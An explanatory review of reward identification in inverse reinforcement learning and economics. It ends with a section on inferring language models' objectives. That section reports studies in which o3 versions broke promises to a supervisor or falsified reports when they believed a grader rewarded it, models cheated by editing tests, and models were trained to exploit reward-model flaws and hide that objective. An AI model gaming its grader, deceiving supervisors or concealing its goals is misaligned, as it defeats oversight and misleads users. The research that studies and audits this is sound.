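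Fu and colleagues proposed the theorem to support adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from an imitator's. The classifier's score has two parts, one meant to capture the reward and the other the potential. Kang points out that even perfect training reveals only ln π(a|s), which a researcher could estimate by counting actions. Splitting it into reward and potential requires conditions that the training procedure can't supply, namely a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, and sufficiently connected states.

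Another option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. In the investment example, Rolland and colleagues used sales, existing capital and new investment. Because only three weights were unknown, two environments were enough to identify the reward exactly, including the constant. As in the hedonic model, the result depends on whether the assumed form is right.

A deadline can also help with identification, as it did in Tsubota's work on time preferences. If the reward doesn't change over time and the final reward is known, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one environment is enough to identify the rest of the reward up to a constant.

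### How different the environments need to be

A rank condition can hold but be of little use when the model is close to an exception. Suppose that in the second environment the robot's buttons swap their effects only once in every hundred presses. The reward is still identified up to a constant, but the robot presses the button that usually leads to the kitchen 80.0%, 79.6% or 80.4% of the time under the three rewards in the table. Suppose the researcher knows the first policy exactly and wants to estimate V(kitchen) − V(hall), the number that distinguishes the three rewards, with a standard error of 0.5. She needs to see about 25 presses if the buttons always swap, but about 250,000 if they swap once in a hundred.

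Failures of the rank condition are harder to notice when the transition probabilities are estimated, because sampling error breaks the exact equalities that cause them. A matrix built from estimates will usually pass even when the true one doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, and any pair that passes it also satisfies the true condition. The test uses the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing the required rank. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this value must exceed about 2.8 times the largest possible error in the estimated transition matrices.

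*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the potential-shaping terms form a subspace of the space of rewards. The subspaces for two environments both contain the constants, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The second-smallest angle is zero if the environments share any other shaping term and small if they nearly do. The larger this second angle is, the better a reward learned from the two environments works in a third. It plays the same role as instrument strength in the schooling example.

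Because the difference between environments matters so much, it makes sense to choose them carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing, from a fixed list, the environment in which to watch the expert next. The method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment expected to give the most information about whatever earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

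They measure success by the most reward an agent could lose by acting on the estimated reward instead of the true one. Their bound on this loss has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be learned from any environment on the list, so no amount of data reduces it. This second part bounds how much reward the agent could lose because of the identification failure.

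In one experiment, the list contained ten environments with 20 states and five actions each. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the estimated rewards in 1,000 new environments.

| How the method picked environments | Worst-case loss, evenly varied list | Worst-case loss, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most informative | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
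| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Using several environments instead of one made the largest difference when the list was evenly varied, and in that case their order hardly mattered. Choosing environments carefully helped when some on the list were nearly redundant. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on them, and imitating the expert remained competitive.

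A second experiment used 100 mazes with three goals. Always picking the most informative maze achieved as much with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. When the expert reaches a goal, its path doesn't show whether it also likes something along the way.

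These experiments are small and assume that the expert is the entropy-regularised agent the theory describes. Villin and colleagues prove that if it isn't, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the limits of a single environment also hold in very general state and action spaces, not only in small problems with finitely many states. With fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent never encounters.

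### Which questions the ambiguity affects

A researcher may not need to recover the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each source of data, and each use of the reward, by its invariances, the changes to the reward that leave it unaffected. A source of data is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to that use. For the robot, one policy is enough to reproduce its behaviour with the original buttons but not to predict what it does after the swap.

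Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, but their theorem concerns rewards that can depend on the state the agent actually reaches. When the dynamics change, a shaping term of that kind adjusts with them, while a table of rewards for states and actions, computed from the old dynamics, stays the same. For example, the first row of the robot table could have come from a robot that gets a reward of 1.39 whenever it arrives in the kitchen. After the swap, that robot would still choose the kitchen 80% of the time, while the reward recorded in the table implies 20%.

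Economists call predictions about changed circumstances counterfactuals. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), examines which of these the data can determine. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) places their article in a growing literature on whether the answer to a policy question is identified, rather than whether the model's parameters are. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) also cites a 2026 sequel by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura, Lima and Souza-Rodrigues.

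An answer can be identified even when the reward isn't. Suppose someone gives the robot a bonus of 1 for every period in the kitchen and leaves the buttons unchanged. All three rewards in the table then predict that the robot will choose the kitchen 87% of the time. They still agree after the bonus because potential shaping cancels out for any reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. A researcher can therefore predict the effect of a known subsidy from one policy, but not the effect of a change in where actions lead.

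Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in a third environment can be safely predicted from two others exactly when observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested a version of this condition for several experts on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent can't influence the wind, so the reward is never identified. But after four experts had been observed under different distributions of wind, a fifth revealed nothing more about the reward. The recovered reward was wrong, yet it led to optimal behaviour under a new distribution of wind. In the investment example, two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour when productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two.

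Both predictions require that the agent still cannot control the wind or productivity. The recovered reward may contain an arbitrary bonus for a north wind, which can make the predictions wrong if the agent is given a way to change the wind.

### Agents with present bias

Changing the discount function also changes the problem, and this matters most for the people Fang and Wang studied. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows any pattern of discounting, including present bias and hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + t).

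Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans, as present bias did in the mammography example. Besides naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate consider a *resolute* agent, who sticks to the original plan even when it no longer looks worthwhile.

The behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines their reward only up to a modified kind of potential shaping. This is almost never enough to work out what the agent would do with ordinary exponential discounting at a factor δ. For every reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds in every environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which some action affects the chance of reaching some non-final state, unless the weight the agent gives to the next period equals δ. A present-biased agent gives it the weight βδ,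 so the exception requires β = 1.

Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, and the researcher knows both. A woman can rest, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the problem, or work, which gives a reward of r now and R in the next period. She works half of the time, so r + 0.63R must be zero. This is true if r and R are both 0, but also if r = −6.3 and R = 10, or if r = 6.3 and R = −10. Without present bias, the value of working would be r + 0.9R, which is 0 for the first pair, 2.7 for the second and −2.7 for the third. She would work 50% of the time under the first pair, 94% under the second and 6% under the third.

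So knowing β and δ doesn't tell the researcher what the woman would do without present bias. Setting R to zero by convention would give an answer, but the answer would depend on that choice. Fang and Wang's estimate of how many women would have mammograms without present bias is a counterfactual of this kind, so the assumed payoffs need defending as well as the estimated β.

Skalse and Abate write that nearly all environments meet their condition. Unlike many generic claims, this one has exceptions that are easy to describe. They are the environments where actions never affect which non-final state comes next, so the agent doesn't have to weigh future reward against immediate reward.

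The theorem also applies to time-consistent agents if the researcher wants to know what they would do with a different discount factor. It concerns what can be learned from behavior in a single environment. If the researcher could also watch the woman in a setting where work gives her a reward of r but leads to nothing afterwards, he could infer r from her choices there and then solve r + 0.63R = 0 for R.

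## Recovering a reward when the agent's rationality is unknown

The earlier results on rewards assume the researcher knows how an agent turns its reward into behaviour. The robot balanced reward against unpredictability in a known way, and even the present-biased woman had a known bias. Real people make mistakes that nobody has fully described, so a researcher has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it from the same choices.

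### Choices that reveal only a product

Suppose coffee gives a man d more units of reward than tea, and he picks coffee with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αd)). The number α measures how sensitive his choices are to reward. If α is zero he picks at random, and if it is large he nearly always picks the drink he likes better.

He picks coffee 73% of the time, which implies that αd = 1. Perhaps α and d are both 1, but he might also like coffee much more and choose carelessly (d = 10, α = 0.1), or barely prefer it and choose very carefully (d = 0.1, α = 10). The data identify only the product, so neither α nor d is identified at any value, just as readings of a sum never revealed the two numbers in it.

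The values α = −1 and d = −1 also fit. In that case he prefers tea and tends to pick whatever he likes less.

To bring him the right drink, a machine needs to know only the sign of d. If it inferred d = −1, it would bring him tea every time. The size of d would matter too if there were only one cup of coffee and two people wanted it.

Researchers usually set the size of the reward by convention. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, notes that a rescaled reward can fit equally well if the noise is rescaled with it. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Behaviour in these games depends only on the ratio of the rewards to a "temperature" τ, which plays the role of 1/α, so the paper fixes the overall size of the reward weights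 in advance. The weights and τ are then identified if and only if a matrix built from the players' behaviour has full rank and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. If the assumed size is wrong, the recovered weights are still in the right proportions.

They also assume that τ is positive. Without that assumption, their equations would have a second solution, with the signs of τ and all the weights reversed. Fixing the size of the reward reduces a curve of solutions to two isolated points, and choosing between them requires an assumption about the agent's rationality.

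### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, replace the single number α with a much more general *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of a person's rationality and biases. The researcher knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

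If nothing is known about the agent's rationality, every reward function fits every policy, because the agent's planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. The identified set is therefore the whole space of rewards, whatever the agent does. Identification fails for every reward, not only for those in an exceptional set.

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, turns it off every morning and sleeps until eight. Most people would say that she wants to get up early and gives in to the comfort of her bed. Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy, which in her case are these:

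| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Zero, whatever happens | Sets the alarm and turns it off, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Reversing both halves of the ordinary explanation gives another that fits her behavior, in which she wants to sleep late but plans as if she wanted the opposite.

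More environments don't help when the robot's planner is unknown, although a second one was enough to identify its reward, up to a constant, when the planner was known. A robot that has the reversed planner and dislikes the kitchen as much as the original robot liked it also chooses the kitchen 80% of the time, both before and after the button swap.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to bound the loss this ignorance can cause. Suppose a machine has to choose between two options on the woman's behalf, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. If it picks one, it may lose 2 relative to the better option. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1. No strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss, even after watching her, because every reward still fits what she does.

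### Does the simplest explanation win?

The more interesting part of the paper is its argument that a preference for simpler theories does not solve this problem. In any science, many absurd theories fit the evidence, and scientists discard them because they are needlessly complicated. A theorem that allows any planner is easy to prove, but without this argument it would be easy to dismiss on the grounds that it relies on such theories.

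Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest pair that fits the woman's policy takes a million bits to write down. Running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than a million bits. A few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does", turn that program into a degenerate pair. If the instructions added in both steps total 100 bits, the degenerate pair is at most 100 bits longer than the shortest pair.

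This step requires a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Somebody could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-symbol description and every other pair a very long one, but that would assume the answer in advance.

The step doesn't show that a preference for simplicity would select a degenerate pair. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so even a difference of 100 bits in a million matters. If the intended pair were the shortest, a rival 100 bits longer would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable. The argument therefore also requires that the intended pair be longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for believing this but offer it only as a conjecture, though their abstract is worded as if they had shown it.

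One argument is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify how much of each price is bias. But the woman's policy already includes the prices she would pay, so the argument shows only that every pair that fits her behaviour is complicated.

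They also point out that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, and people shown the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risky choices, disagreed about the right answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Picking one intended pair would then require information about who is judging, which the policy doesn't contain. This is a better reason. The remaining reason, that thinkers have looked for a simple method for thousands of years without finding one, is suggestive at most.

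All three are compatible with the intended pair being the shortest. Suppose the brain stored goals in one place and made plans in another. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might copy that structure, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain that structure too. Physics seems to be similar. One could describe the universe by laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event, but the shortest way to write that list would probably use the real laws.

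The brain is probably not so neatly organised. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes rather than from a rational agent with some noise added. If he is right, the shortest program for human behaviour need not contain anything we would recognise as a goal. The conjecture is therefore plausible for people, but it could easily be false for, say, a chess program whose designer wrote the goal and the search procedure separately.

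The argument is stronger for the reversed pair, which differs from the ordinary one by only a couple of minus signs. Which pair is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in instruction for finding the largest or the smallest number in a list, which is unrelated to the woman.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A penalty for slow programs doesn't count against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs in the table, but a researcher could get around this by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the reward for doing what the agent does in the other half.

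Looking inside the agent might help. In an example from an appendix to the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone reading her program could see whether she computed her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for, which is hard to work out for software and much harder for a brain.

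### Writing down particular biases

A researcher who can't allow for every possible planner can restrict the model to a few realistic ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for an agent that has false beliefs, discounts the future hyperbolically and chooses with some noise. The method starts with a prior over these traits and the agent's preferences, then updates it on the agent's actions.

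In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop just before she gets there. She started closer to another branch of the same shop. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she should have gone to that branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A naive present-biased agent would do what she did, giving in to a temptation it had not foreseen. But Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may like the second branch better. When Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain her route, these two kinds of explanation were more common than temptation, and the model also ranked them higher.

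They then showed 50 people three trips by one agent, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54% of the people also thought she did. A model without present bias implied that she prefers doughnuts. The example shows well that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but the agreement between the model and the people is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. With a margin of error of 7 points, 54% is consistent with an even split. The 0.59 would also be higher if the researcher assumed less noise at the start. And because the benchmark is people's judgements, a match would show that the model's inferences resemble people's, not that they are right about the agent.

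The model never considers a reversed agent, because its noise parameter runs from random choice to perfect maximisation and stops there.

Knowing the bias can even make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so its behaviour doesn't show which reward is larger. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the agent starts out making mistakes and improves with experience. It proves guarantees for some versions of this assumption and some methods of inference, and proves that no guarantee is possible for others. An agent that gets better at obtaining its reward can't be one that minimises it, so here too the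 assumption about rationality determines the reward's sign.

### Learning the biases from many tasks

Any list of biases will leave some out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) therefore tries to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy.

They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily in each new task, but not the reversed planner, which is just as consistent. So they add one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, which lets them train the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjust the planner and rewards together. The second is that the researcher knows the true reward in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those.

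To apply the known-reward approach to the man who picks coffee 73% of the time, suppose he also chooses between two prizes, and the researcher knows that one is worth 2 units more to him. If he picks that prize 73% of the time, α must be 0.5. If α is the same for drinks, coffee is worth 2 units more to him than tea, which settles both the size and the sign of the difference. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known, as when a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

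Shah and colleagues tested their methods on small simulated mazes. The twelve demonstrators were an optimal one, five biased ones (naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), and a noisy version of each of these six. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

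| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
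| Assume optimality, with an exact planner instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their results support this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scored 96. With noise, it scored 48, far below either learning method, although an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better.

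The method that learned everything from scratch had neither of the extra assumptions, and the reward it inferred was almost worthless. Yet it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, while every other method predicted no more than 64%. A researcher who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that learned least about the demonstrator's reward.

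Christiano had warned that a machine with a perfect model of a person can imitate her, but that this isn't enough to do better than she does. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't measure that.

The demonstrators were all simulated, and each kept the same bias across mazes. Real people use different rules of thumb in different situations, so a planner learned from someone's bets may not describe how she chooses a job.

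### Deciding what counts as a mistake

All of these methods succeed by assuming something the person's behaviour couldn't have shown. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and think researchers should state them openly. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, those who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

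Economists also rely on assumptions that their data can't test, such as that rainfall doesn't affect the demand for a crop. But that assumption is a claim about the world, so other evidence could in principle bear on it. Calling a choice a mistake seems to be a different kind of claim. Most people would agree that paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number is a mistake, and that paying more because it tastes better is not. A record of what someone paid includes both effects as facts about their behaviour, and it's hard to see what further record of behaviour would show which one is the mistake.

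Some normative assumptions are very weak. One is that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. This rules out the possibility that the man who picks coffee 73% of the time prefers tea, but it doesn't determine how strongly he prefers coffee, or whether the woman with the alarm clock really wants to get up.

### Populations that mix several types

People in a population may decide in different ways, and a researcher might want to know how many decide in each way. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when the overall shares of people choosing each option are enough to determine how common each type is. In their model, a type is a list of the probabilities of choosing each option. The researcher knows which options each type could choose, for example that vegans never choose animal products.

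By their main theorem, the mix of types is generically identified if each type can be matched to a different option that it might choose, and otherwise it is identified nowhere. For instance, two types that can only ever choose the same option are impossible to tell apart. "Generically" here means for almost all values of the model's parameters, which include the types' choice probabilities. The exceptions are the values at which the types' lists of choice probabilities are linearly dependent, so that different mixes produce the same overall shares. These values have measure zero, as in the latent class models.

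Kops and colleagues stress that the researcher needs only qualitative knowledge of the types. That is enough to check the theorem's condition, but not to compute the mix of types. Suppose one type always chooses x, the other sometimes does, and 60% of people choose x. Half the population could be of the first type, with the second type choosing x 20% of the time, or a fifth could be of the first type, with the second choosing x half the time. The theorem's condition holds, but the researcher can't find the mix without knowing the second type's probabilities.

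One of their examples can naturally be read as describing reversed agents. Suppose a share s of people always choose the better of two options and the rest always choose the worse one. Everyone except the researcher can see which is better, and option x is better with probability f. The share choosing x is then fs + (1 − f)(1 − s). If f = 0.8 and 62% choose x, then s = 0.7.

The exception is f = 1/2, where half of the population chooses x whatever the mix is. This is only one point between 0 and 1, but it is also the value that a researcher who knew nothing about the options would assume first. Values close to it are nearly as bad. If f = 0.51, going from a population that always chooses well to one that always chooses badly changes the share choosing x by only two percentage points. With 10,000 independent choices, the standard error of s would be about 0.25, compared with 0.008 if f = 0.8.

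The researcher also has to know f, because f = 0.2 and s = 0.3 produce the same 62%. Kops and colleagues show that watching the same people make three separate choices can generically identify both the mix and each type's probabilities, again only up to relabelling. This follows from the same theorem of Kruskal's that Allman and colleagues used.

Relabelling the types is harmless in many latent class models, and Kops and colleagues note that a type can often be identified by the options it never chooses. Here both types sometimes choose each option, so the data cannot show which label belongs to which type. The researcher can learn that 70% of people have one habit and 30% have the opposite one, but not which group is choosing what is better for it.

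## Inferring the objectives of trained language models

A researcher can study a language model far more closely than she can study a person. She can ask it the same question a thousand times, train copies of it to hold different beliefs, and inspect every number inside it. In principle, she can know the probability of every possible output after any prompt. But she doesn't know how well the model pursues its objective, if it has one, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward fits any behaviour still applies.

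It is also less clear what the unknown parameter is, because researchers use the word "objective" in several ways.

| Meaning of "objective" | When it is well defined |
|---|---|
| The reward that the developer used in training | Always, because it is a program that the developer ran |
| A utility function that summarises the model's choices | When the choices are consistent enough to form a ranking |
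| Whatever the model's behaviour responds to | For a stated range of inputs |

The last meaning needs a stated range of settings because the answer may vary between them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model might choose its actions by what satisfies users in ordinary chat but by what earns a high score in coding tasks, in which case it would have no single objective to identify.

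### The user and the grader

Suppose a company trains a model to write code. Users describe the programs they want, and an automated grader scores the model's code by running tests on it. After training, the model's objective might be to help the user or to do what the grader rewards. When the tests check exactly what the user wants, the same code is best under both objectives. Every observation from such cases is equally probable under both, so a researcher who starts at even odds between them is still at even odds after a billion observations.

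The model could also give weight w to the grader and 1 − w to the user. Suppose it chooses between two versions of a program. As with coffee and tea, the log odds of its choice are α times the difference in reward. If the user and the grader both value one version at 1 and the other at 0, the log odds are α whatever w is. We can infer α, the model's sensitivity to reward, from such choices, but every w from 0 to 1 fits them, so w is not identified at any parameter value.

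If the user wants one version and the grader rewards the other, the log odds of choosing the grader's version are α(2w − 1). Suppose the model picks the better version 88% of the time when user and grader agree, which implies α = 2, and picks the grader's version 73% of the time when they disagree. Then 2(2w − 1) = 1, so w = 0.75. We can't identify w from agreements alone, however many we observe, but adding one kind of disagreement is enough, whatever the value of w.

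Disagreements are easy to construct. A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a prompt that asked for a random odd number but included a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered 4.

But capable models often recognise such tests. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. For a model that reasons this way, the objectives of siding with the user and earning the grader's reward again lead to the same output.

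### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by training it instead of prompting it. They train it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though some fact were true. The documents describe what various parties want but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate behavior it has read about in them.

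The first experiments instilled one party's preference at a time, but this method could not identify which party a model was trained to please. In tests on several models, each trained to please a known party, each model changed its coding style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

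They then made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses single quotation marks than the second does. Anything that affects both copies equally, such as a general habit of using single quotation marks, cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four successive versions of o3, saved during a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three neutral points of coding style, two directions of belief, and six pairings of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and every other party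 grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. Of the four main sets of tasks, two showed clear growth in the grader gap and two showed mixed results.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

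| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern. So the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

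The weight on the grader did not necessarily grow. In the weighted model above, the gap in log odds is 2α times the difference between two parties' weights, so it also grows if α does, meaning that later versions respond more strongly to everything they have learned. The other pairings are some evidence against this, since a larger α should also widen the gap between, say, users and the EU regulation. But if those two have about equal weight, the gap stays near zero for any α. This objection is an inference from the design. Højmark and colleagues tested related explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the results. In either case, the later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader rewarded.

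Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose objectives they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the right party. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its sign.

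Changes did well in another check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one point of style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not distinguish another pair of objectives. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and pursue something else later. The model would behave the same way under either objective while a grader is present and its approval matters. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both.

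### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a known objective to test whether investigators could find it. They trained the model to exploit invented flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The invented flaws included giving higher scores to answers that recommended films or used unnecessary decimal places. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective.

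Direct questions reveal little about a model trained to conceal its objective, but unusual formats can get around the concealment. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the *user's* next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant that behaved strangely. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and repeats the experiment with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. In the replication, both methods essentially stopped working once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

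The replication did find evidence inside the model. One pattern of internal activity appeared both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents from which it had learned about the flaws. The researchers aren't sure that noticing this pattern would have led an investigator to the objective.

They also checked whether the model had an objective or only a collection of habits. They left five of the flaws out of the training stage that rewarded exploitation, so the model knew of these only from documents. Rewarding it for exploiting the other flaws also made it exploit these five more, which separately learned habits would not explain.

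*AuditBench* compares kinds of access more systematically. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI investigator questions a model, submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right.

| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
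| Have the model continue raw text, from prompts written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Have the model write users' messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Write the opening of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Read reports from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped with some models, but never as much as the best prompting methods. Extra tools could also do harm. For instance, models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

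How the models were trained mattered just as much. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, but only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

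These experiments test whether an investigator can think of the true answer. Identification also requires ruling out the other answers, which a list of ten guesses doesn't do. A planted objective is unusually easy to distinguish from its rivals, since a model that recommends films in an answer about photosynthesis behaves differently from a merely helpful one even on an ordinary question. Both points are inferences from the experiments' design, not findings.

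### Utilities fitted to choices

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to cancel any preference for one letter. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the model prefers x to y with probability

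Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The utilities are not fully identified, because adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves the formula unchanged. But some uses of the utilities don't depend on such changes. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Neither change affects this exchange rate, because it depends only on which outcomes have equal utility.

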